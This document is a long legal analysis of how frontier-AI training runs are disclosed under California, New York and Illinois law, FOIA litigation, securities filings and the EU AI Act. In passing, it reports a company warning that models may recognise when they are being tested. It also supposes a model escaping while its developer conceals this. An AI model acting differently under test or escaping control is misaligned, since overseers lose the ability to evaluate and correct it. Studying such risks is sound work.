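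The Illinois Act uses the $500 million revenue test for large developers and largely tracks the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It therefore very probably uses the 10^26 threshold too. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The agency also receives regular summaries of the risks of internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The penalties are the same as New York's.

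Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later, and that the Act sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The developer must send the report to the agency and the attorney general, and the Act also has rules on publishing it. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements rather than the safety of the model, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Still, the audit gives the attorney general an outsider's account of whether the company did what it promised, which California's law does not.

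### A training run for internal use only

Suppose a company that has trained frontier models before and has well over $500 million in revenue plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Part of the team works in each of the three states. The company wants the model to help its own researchers and has no plan to release it. The run will take about 87 days on the 100,000 chips that would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. It starts on 1 February 2027, passes 10^26 operations around 2 March and ends around 29 April.

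| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place before the run | Published safety framework | Published framework and disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| 1 February 2027, run starts | No filing | No filing | No filing |
| Staff use the model from May | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The same | Regular summaries |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
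| No public release | No transparency report | No transparency report | Probably no transparency report |
| 1 January 2028 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Annual audits begin |

The dates for Illinois are the least certain. Davis Wright Tremaine says the framework duty also starts in 2028. The summaries and incident reports presumably start on 1 January 2027, when most new Illinois laws take effect.

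Under the abandoned federal proposal, the company would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security by 15 October 2026 if it had already planned the run by then. Under the state laws, officials might first learn of the model from a summary in the summer of 2027, after the run had ended. They would receive that summary only if the company had made an assessment, because the California and New York laws require a summary of "any assessment" but do not say when to make one. A company's framework, which the company writes itself, may specify the timing. It is also unclear whether a half-trained model is in "internal use", so the state might not learn of tests on the copies that developers save during a run.

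The penalties are small compared with the cost of such a run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this run would cost about $420 million. A company that trained for 87 days without a New York disclosure statement would owe $87,000 in daily penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, would add about a quarter of one per cent to the cost. Several violations would cost more, and large companies care about being caught breaking the law, but the penalties alone would not deter them.

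### Enforcement by citizens

New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law contains no such clause. Under the California law, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, but other legal remedies are preserved.

This omission could matter under California's unfair competition law, which the four non-profits in San Francisco rely on. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's supreme court let an anti-smoking organisation use that law to sue shops accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the law on cigarette sales gave private parties no right to sue. A competitor or customer who lost money because a developer ignored its published framework might sue in the same way for an injunction, though not for penalties. The developer would argue that the legislature meant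 the attorney general to be the only enforcer. The text better supports the claimant, but no appeals court seems to have ruled on the question.

Nobody can realistically force an attorney general to sue. Under New York's Act, the attorney general "may" bring an action, and California's Act allows its attorney general to seek a penalty but does not require it. State courts, like federal ones, will order an official to perform a definite duty but will rarely tell a prosecutor which cases to bring. A member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the California or New York office, which "may" review that report but "shall" review one from a developer.

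Some of the duties on state officials are specific enough to enforce. For example, California's emergency office must produce its incident report every year from 2027. If it did not, a Californian could ask a state court for a writ of mandate, an order to perform a public duty. California's courts often let citizens seek this writ without showing a special injury, so she would avoid most of the difficulties the Ohio resident faces in federal court. Even if she won, the report she obtained would omit the companies' names.

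### What employees can do

Employees of AI developers know things about training runs that the public does not, and California protects some of them from retaliation for reporting concerns. The strongest protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. This protection does not cover disclosures to newspapers.

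Unlike a member of the public, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

Illinois and California both require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly cites this channel as making Illinois's whistleblower rules stronger than California's. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to public safety.

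These protections only partly make up for the lack of a duty to report a run. A company can start a large run in secret without breaking any of the three laws if its framework and any disclosure statement are in order. An engineer who told the attorney general only that a run of 3 × 10^26 operations had begun would not be reporting a violation or a specific danger. The attorney general would also not have to act on the information.

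### Disclosure to investors

Securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the risks that could hurt its investors. Investors can sue if the company's registration statement contains a false statement or omits material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Anthropic published its registration statement in late October 2026 and an amended version in November.

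CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks took up nearly a third of the 335-page October filing and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX listed 38 pages of risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes a warning in the amended version that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and adds that runs may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

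An earlier draft of Anthropic's IPO filing discussed safety in more detail, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. In that draft, Anthropic warned that a model could acquire capabilities during training that nobody notices until after release. It also said that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can reveal.

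A regulator could not learn from any of these passages when the next training run will start or how large it will be. Securities law does not require companies to disclose this unless investors need it to judge the business, and it covers dangers to everyone else only so far as they might cost shareholders money. Boston 25 News quotes a warning that a serious incident at any AI company could "adversely affect our business", which is the kind of disclosure the law requires. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. He may be right about the tone, but the company has hardly hidden the problem, since it devotes 93 pages of the prospectus to risk and says that AI might threaten humanity.

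The statements are more useful as evidence. A company can face liability for what it tells investors, so it cannot easily dismiss a warning as marketing when a claimant quotes it in court. The San Francisco non-profits have already used Anthropic's warning about uninsurable losses in this way.

The Ohio resident could buy a share in the developer and claim her loss if the company had misled investors and the price fell, but she would recover only money, and the court would not order the company to test its next model. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened, so a developer that warned that a model might escape while concealing that one already had would be open to such a claim. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to publish a prospectus.

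Employees have a stronger position when they report fraud on investors. Anyone who reports such fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The programme covers employees in every state, including those whose jobs are not covered by California's strongest protection.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

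In May 2025, before any of the three laws existed in its final form, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national standard. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* named the order as a possible source of federal opposition to New York's law.

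To displace a state statute, the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed any law displacing the three state acts. The incoming Democratic majorities may be less willing to pass one, but preemption could return as part of a bargain over a federal safety law. The companies want one set of rules, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves the state laws in place.

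The state laws also let developers meet some of their duties by following federal standards instead. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then follow that document, even if it does not require any report to California. New York has a similar rule but requires developers to send the state a copy of each report. Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster, also allows federal standards to substitute for its rules on risk mitigation and audits.

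The Super Intelligence Force has already told AI laboratories to report incidents. If it published a standard strict enough for California to designate, a developer could choose to report to the federal government instead of the state. Even if the federal standard were voluntary, a developer that chose to rely on it would violate California law by failing to meet it, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty against a large developer.

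## Obtaining the records the government holds

The state laws require reports to officials, who keep most of them from the public, and no federal law requires reports on training runs. The Ohio resident can still use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 to request records the Commerce Department already has. Unlike the Defense Production Act, FOIA gives the agency a specific duty and a deadline, and it gives her a right to sue. The agency must hand over the records she requests unless one of nine exemptions covers them.

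### From request to lawsuit

Almost anyone may request records without giving a reason. The request only has to describe the records well enough for an official to find them. A request for "everything about AI" would be too vague, but one for "the answers developers gave to the department's survey of January 2024" would be specific enough.

FOIA covers agencies, including some White House offices, but not the President or staff whose only job is to advise him. This exemption could block access to the incident reports that AI companies send to the Super Intelligence Force. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a federal judge in Washington held that FOIA covered an AI commission because Congress had made it an "establishment" in the executive branch. The President, instead of Congress, created the force, so government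 lawyers might argue that it only advises him. The resident would be wise to send the same request to the departments that work with the force.

An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. The D.C. Circuit held in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2013) that the agency must at least tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why, so acknowledging the request is not enough. The requester can go straight to court if the agency misses the deadline, but must appeal within the agency before suing if it refuses in time.

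Agencies routinely miss the deadline. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, people filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade ago, and the backlog also hit a record. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

A requester can ask the agency to process her request ahead of others, and the agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to do so. She must show either an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. The second ground is open only to people whose main activity is spreading information, such as journalists. The resident would have to rely on the first, and an official, like a judge, would probably find that the danger from a future training run is not imminent.

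In court, the government must justify each refusal, and the judge decides the question afresh. Requesters have difficulty contesting refusals because only the government knows what the documents contain, so the D.C. Circuit in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) required an itemised list, now called a Vaughn index. For each record, the agency must describe what it is withholding, name the exemption and explain why it applies. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Judges can check the agency's claims by reading the records in private.

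Judges can also set a timetable. In May 2026, Judge Beryl Howell gave three departments until 1 July to finish searching for records about federal agents at polling stations, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC’s Records Inquiry* (2026) reported. She then wanted 500 pages a month for each request. But judges also give agencies more time. In February 2026, another judge paused a case against the Food and Drug Administration for 18 months because a Texas court had already ordered it to produce so many other records, according to FOIA Advisor, a blog on the Act.

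### The exemptions that matter for training runs

Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. The classification is proper if they followed the executive order on classification, which lists the subjects they may classify and requires them to identify the damage that disclosure could do. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The resident might get that reply if she asked whether the government knew of a particular company's next training run.

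Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to keep secret. The Justice Department keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted. The Defense Production Act very probably qualifies because of its confidentiality clause, which would have covered developers' answers under the 2024 proposal. The clause normally applies if the President deems the information confidential or the company that supplied it requests confidentiality. An official who wilfully violates the clause can go to prison for up to a year.

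This clause creates a problem for the resident, who wants to use the same section to make developers report their runs. If she won a reporting rule, every developer would ask for confidential treatment, and she would never see the reports. She could still request a count of the runs reported, or the department's own analysis with the company details removed. Neither would simply repeat what a company had supplied, though the government might argue that, with so few developers, even a total would reveal something about individual companies.

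Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government got from someone else. Until 2019, an agency often had to show that releasing such information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The size and start date of a planned training run would nearly always meet that test.

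Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision. It is meant to let officials argue frankly and change their minds. It does not normally protect the decision itself, since the public is entitled to know the rules an agency applies.

### Protect Democracy's requests

The main test of these exemptions on frontier AI concerns the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

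On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies share information about software vulnerabilities. The group requested expedited processing.

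El-Mallawany (2026), a lawyer for the group, describes the agencies' responses in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*. ONCD wrote on the tenth day that it would need "more than 20 days due to limited resources". El-Mallawany treated this as a refusal to expedite and appealed the next day, but got no reply. The science office told her it could not accept requests as email attachments, so she pasted the text into an email. Commerce and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests by the end of the month.

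ONCD had also been slow to respond to a conservative group, America First Legal (2026). In December 2025, it took six days to refuse the group's request for expedited processing, and it had sent nothing more when the group sued early the next year.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the agencies' ordinary 20 working days to respond ran out. It could sue early because the agencies had already missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September. It argued that the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE were about to expire, that new models were already passing through the review, and that California legislators were voting on AI standards without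 having seen the federal ones.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, records given to AI companies about the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. Dropping the broader requests covering everyone officials had considered or invited made the search easier and removed an excuse for delay.

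ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October and released nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes ONCD's letter and the Vaughn index. ONCD had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
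| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index shows that officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework, which supports the view that an informal approval system preceded the written rules. It lists no record described as the terms of GOLD EAGLE, so either the companies joined without written terms or the agencies did not find them.

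The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. No court seems to have ruled on it by early December.

### Whether the exemptions fit an unclassified framework

On 3 August a White House official reportedly told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The natural reading is that the official was admitting the framework was unclassified. Three months later, the government claimed Exemption 1 for the whole text, saying its release could cause "grave damage to national security".

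An anonymous remark to a reporter is weaker evidence in court than the executive order itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Protect Democracy was careful to say it had no interest in the benchmarks or the threshold.

The government could explain the contradiction by saying that somebody classified the framework after the official spoke. The classification order that President Obama issued in 2009 permits this even after a FOIA request has arrived, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. If that is what happened, the government should have to prove that it followed the procedure. If the framework was classified from the start, it should have to explain why White House staff went over it with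 companies in early August, and whether everyone in those meetings had a security clearance. (They may have. Large AI companies employ people with clearances.)

The government has a respectable argument for keeping part of the text secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that some aspects of the evaluations need to stay secret. The framework was also supposed to cover cybersecurity and insider risk while the government has a model, and those details could help someone steal it. This justifies redacting passages, but all seven pages are unlikely to be equally dangerous to release. In *Tax Analysts v. IRS*, decided on 14 October 2026, a judge let the tax authority protect "data cards" that its AI models use to choose partnerships to audit. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge still found the agency's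 explanation inadequate because it had not shown how much non-exempt material the cards contained or how that material was spread through them.

The other two exemptions claimed for the framework look weaker. For Exemption 3, ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which requires officials to withhold only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" shared with the government. A description of a flaw in a company's software would qualify, but rules that the government wrote and shared with companies do not appear to, though a passage quoting a company's security measures might.

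The Exemption 5 claim is weaker because the framework is finished and outsiders know what is in it. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that the exemption did not cover documents exchanged with Native American tribes who had their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies also have their own interest in how the government reviews their models. ONCD also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect a final document. But the D.C. Circuit held in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that the White House gives up this privilege for a document it voluntarily shows to people outside the government. The government could still answer that it only described the text in meetings with outsiders and never handed it over.

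A close precedent favours Protect Democracy. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), the government claimed the same privilege for a presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive was unclassified, and officials had distributed it widely. Judge Ellen Huvelle read it in private, ordered its release and objected to governing by "secret law".

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so classification will probably decide the dispute over the framework. Judges usually accept a detailed and plausible sworn explanation from national security officials unless something in the record contradicts it. Here the order and the official's remark both appear to contradict it, so the judge will most likely demand a fuller explanation or read the seven pages herself. Agencies sometimes claim exemptions that don't apply. In a case against the CIA, the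 U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the agency had withheld in full 19 documents that were already public.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the May draft of the executive order. The draft predates the President's decision, and ONCD says it contains discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so it fits well within Exemption 5. Oddly, the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published for Protect Democracy, that the process was set up without "legal authority of any kind". That is too strong, since a truly voluntary arrangement needs much less authority than a compulsory one. But if four agencies searched properly and found only a draft, nobody seems to have written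 down the final legal reasoning.

For the 28 messages, Exemption 4 is the government's best claim, and it would not depend on whether the framework was classified. ONCD argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. Protect Democracy can answer that the government itself decides whether to clear a partner, so that decision did not come from any company. Both points are right within limits, and a sensible compromise would be to redact the names and release any conditions attached to access.

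### Why standing is easy here

Protect Democracy asked for records and did not get them. When a statute entitles someone to information, being denied it can itself be a concrete harm, which lawyers call informational injury. Protect Democracy therefore did not have to show that a frontier model was likely to hurt anyone or that publishing the framework would make anyone safer.

The Supreme Court relied on that idea in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Two groups sued to see how an American Bar Association committee assessed candidates for federal judgeships, under a law that opens the meetings and papers of federal advisory committees to the public. The government argued that the groups had suffered no injury of their own. The Court compared them to FOIA requesters, who need to show only that they sought specific records and were refused. The groups had standing, but they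 lost because the Court decided the law did not cover the committee.

*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) extended standing to sue to cases about information in private hands. A group of voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, should have to register as a political committee and disclose its donors and spending. The commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the voters could sue because the law as they read it entitled them to the information and they would use it to judge candidates. They could sue even though the commission might use its discretion to dismiss the complaint again for a different reason.

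*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the case about false terrorist alerts on credit files, added a limit. The credit bureau had sent people their files in one envelope and the alert in another, and the second envelope did not repeat the summary of their rights. Only Ramirez showed that he had opened the second envelope. The Court held that receiving information in the wrong format, with no adverse effects, is not an injury. It distinguished *Akins* and *Public Citizen*, where the claimants had not received the information at all and had relied on laws meant to inform the public.

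Some courts have since required plaintiffs to show more than a refusal to release records. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Scott* (2022), the Fifth Circuit dismissed a suit for Texas voter records because the groups had not shown what harm followed from the refusal. FOIA requesters have had less trouble establishing standing in Washington, D.C. Judge Timothy Kelly found that a watchdog group had standing to challenge the closure of a FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control, according to Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward*. In May 2026, Judge John Bates went further and treated a substantial risk that the White House would fail to preserve presidential records as an injury to groups that regularly request them, according to Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*.

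The resident should still state in her complaint how she would use the records. She could say that she needs them for her petition to Commerce. Including this has no downside for her and would probably satisfy even the Fifth Circuit.

None of this helps her challenge the missing reporting rule. She could use *Akins* if a statute already entitled the public to information about training runs, but no federal statute does. A right to have the government collect information is also different from a right to see it. The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in 2017, when it held that a privacy group could not sue over a missing privacy assessment of a plan to collect voters' data. The court reasoned that Congress had required such assessments to protect people's privacy, not to keep the group informed.

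### Records that nobody has

Even if the resident won everything they sought under FOIA, they would still not know about most training runs. The Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and still controls, and it does not require anyone to gather new information.

Privately held data do not become agency records just because the government paid for them or has a right to demand them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded study of diabetes drugs. The federal department had a right to obtain the data but had never exercised that right, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. Similarly, a clause in a defence contract that lets officials inspect a developer's training logs would not help the resident get those logs unless an official had obtained them.

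Commerce should have some answers to its 2024 survey. It may also have test results from its AI testing centre, and companies may have told the government about unfinished models under the framework. All of these records are likely to fall under FOIA Exemption 3 or 4, and even together they would not provide a list of training runs. The petitioner's most useful request might be for the department's papers on the abandoned 2024 rule. Evidence that officials thought the information was necessary would help her petition, although Exemption 5 would protect much of the internal debate.

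### Publishing without a request

FOIA requires agencies to post some records on their own initiative, including policy statements they have adopted and records requested at least three times. If the framework counts as such a policy statement, the agency that adopted it should have put the unclassified parts online in August. But courts disagree about whether a judge can order an agency to publish such records. The D.C. Circuit held in 2017 that a judge can order the agency to give them to the person who sues, but not to publish them. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that a judge can also order publication.

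El-Mallawany cites an essay by Jake Taylor, the founding director of Commerce's AI testing centre, who argues that the government should produce public, standardised testing tools in addition to publishing rules. He thinks the value of trusted, independent standards justifies the loss of secrecy. His former job gives the argument some weight, because he knows what the tests involve. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, but the government could largely address this by publishing the methods and withholding some of the questions.

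The closest existing model for disclosing training runs is the public federal database of clinical trials. Since 2007, the law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to register them there within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and later to report the results. In *Seife v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2020), a journalist and a former health official successfully challenged the government's reading of the law, which had excused many sponsors from posting results. They could sue because Congress had given the public a right to the results.

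A register of training runs above 10^26 operations could work the same way. Officials would again raise the objection about foreign spies, and developers would add that the register showed competitors their plans. Those are good reasons to leave out locations and to publish the size of a run in broad bands, perhaps some months after it ends, but weaker reasons to publish nothing. In a voluntary system, a company that expects publication may also stop sharing, but that objection mostly doesn't apply once reporting is compulsory.

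Such a law would do more for the resident than the confidential reports she has been asking Commerce to collect. If the department left a run off the register, she could sue over the missing entry without proving that the run would hurt her.

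## Duties to act under European and human rights law

The European Union (EU) already requires part of what the Ohio resident wants from the Commerce Department. Under its AI Act, developers must tell the European Commission about very large training runs, often before they begin. The Commission can investigate a model and have it taken off the market, but it is hard to make the Commission use these powers because EU courts admit very few private suits over official inaction. Another route is European human rights law, which obliges governments to protect people's lives and which courts have used to order action on climate change.

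### What a developer must report

The AI Act regulates training runs through the models they produce. Under *Article 51* (European Commission online text), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's heavier duties.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception. Developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

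The run of 3 × 10^26 operations that starts on 1 February 2027 uses 100,000 chips and would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. If the company approved the run on 1 December 2026 and planned to sell the model in Europe, then on the natural reading of the Act it had to notify the Commission by 15 December, nearly seven weeks before the start. California, New York and Illinois would still have received no notice.

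But the company in that example wanted the model only for its own researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, explains that the Act covers developers only if they place a model on the EU market. Under another recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which a lawyer could read as covering internal use. But recitals cannot create duties that the articles leave out, so an American company that uses its model only internally probably has no duty to give notice.

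Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, as the European Commission (2025) set out in its guidelines. The summary helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, but it doesn't reveal when or where a training run took place.

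### What the Commission must do and what it may do

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, states that national authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

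| Step | Wording | What a claimant with standing could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current | "shall" | The list, without trade secrets |
| Reject a developer's unsupported claim that its model is an exception | "shall" | A rejection |
| Update the 10^25 threshold | "shall", but only "when necessary" | Very little |
| Designate a model that no developer has notified | "may" | Nothing definite |
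| Demand information or test a model | "may" | Nothing definite |
| Require risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | "may" | Nothing definite |

The list is the closest thing in EU law to a public register of frontier models. The duty to update the threshold looks more powerful, but the Commission decides when an update is necessary. An update could also either lower the threshold, because training methods are improving, or raise it, because a growing number of ordinary models pass 10^25 floating-point operations.

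The European Commission's strongest powers are all optional. Under *Article 93* in the Commission's text, it "may" ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises instead. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but he did not accept a duty to do so. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

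In practice the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents developers. According to Mondaq, some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests with reporters, and cash.ch's *Brüssel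 fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

This is more than the Commerce Department has done, and it makes a suit over inaction harder to win, because a regulator that has begun asking questions can say it is still considering what to do with the answers.

### Who can prompt the Commission

Under the Act, "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and supply enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises to examine the complaint and to say if it falls outside its remit, but does not promise a decision.

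A company dissatisfied with how the Commission handled its complaint could rely on competition law by analogy. In competition cases, EU courts require the Commission to examine complaints carefully and, if the complainant persists, to issue a reasoned rejection that the complainant can challenge. The Commission would answer that competition regulations set out that procedure and the AI Act doesn't. The company's argument is reasonable, since a right to complain is of little use without a right to a reply, but no court has accepted it for AI.

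The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, has more leverage. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the Future of Life Institute, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, and the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. This is a discrete duty, like the duty to answer a petition in American law, but it must be met much sooner. The Office need not use its powers, because under *Article 90* in the European Commission's text the Commission "may" act on an alert.

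Members of the public have much less recourse. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but excludes complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. The Future of Life Institute suggests an indirect route in which a citizen complains to her national authority, which must take the complaint into account and may ask the Commission to act. The institute concedes that this reading of the law is untested. The route also requires a functioning national authority, and in March 2026, according to Marcelin, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

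Any EU citizen or resident can also complain of maladministration to the European Ombudsman without proving an injury. The Ombudsman can embarrass the Commission but cannot order it to act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, filed such a complaint in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Act requires developers to record the energy their models use, including during development, but the code of practice that the Commission supports seems to excuse them when they lack the data. The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The complaint seems to be the nearest anyone has come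 to formally challenging how the Commission applies the Act to training.

### Suing the Commission for failure to act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows suits against EU institutions that unlawfully fail to act. The claimant must first formally call on the institution to take a specific step. The institution then has two months to "define its position". If it does not, the claimant has two more months to sue. Someone who called on the Commission to act on 1 March 2027 could go to court from 1 May until about 1 July. The American petitioners who won their cases on delay had mostly waited years.

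The speed of an Article 265 action is of limited use to a private claimant, who usually can no longer pursue it once the Commission replies, even if the reply is a refusal. She would then have to challenge the refusal under Article 263, which has its own strict standing rules. If she won under Article 265, the court would only declare that the Commission had broken the law, leaving the Commission to take the necessary steps.

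The duty must also be specific. In *Parliament v Council* (1985), the European Parliament complained that national ministers had never created the common transport policy that the treaty promised. The Court of Justice would not rule against the ministers for lacking a common policy, because it could not say which measures the policy had to contain. It did rule against them for failing to open international transport to companies from other member states, a task the treaty defined clearly enough. An American judge applying *Norton* would probably have ruled the same way on both points.

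A clear deadline makes a claim for failure to act much stronger. EU law required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it first needed to study the economic effects. Sweden sued, and in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, held that nothing in the law allowed the Commission to wait for such a study.

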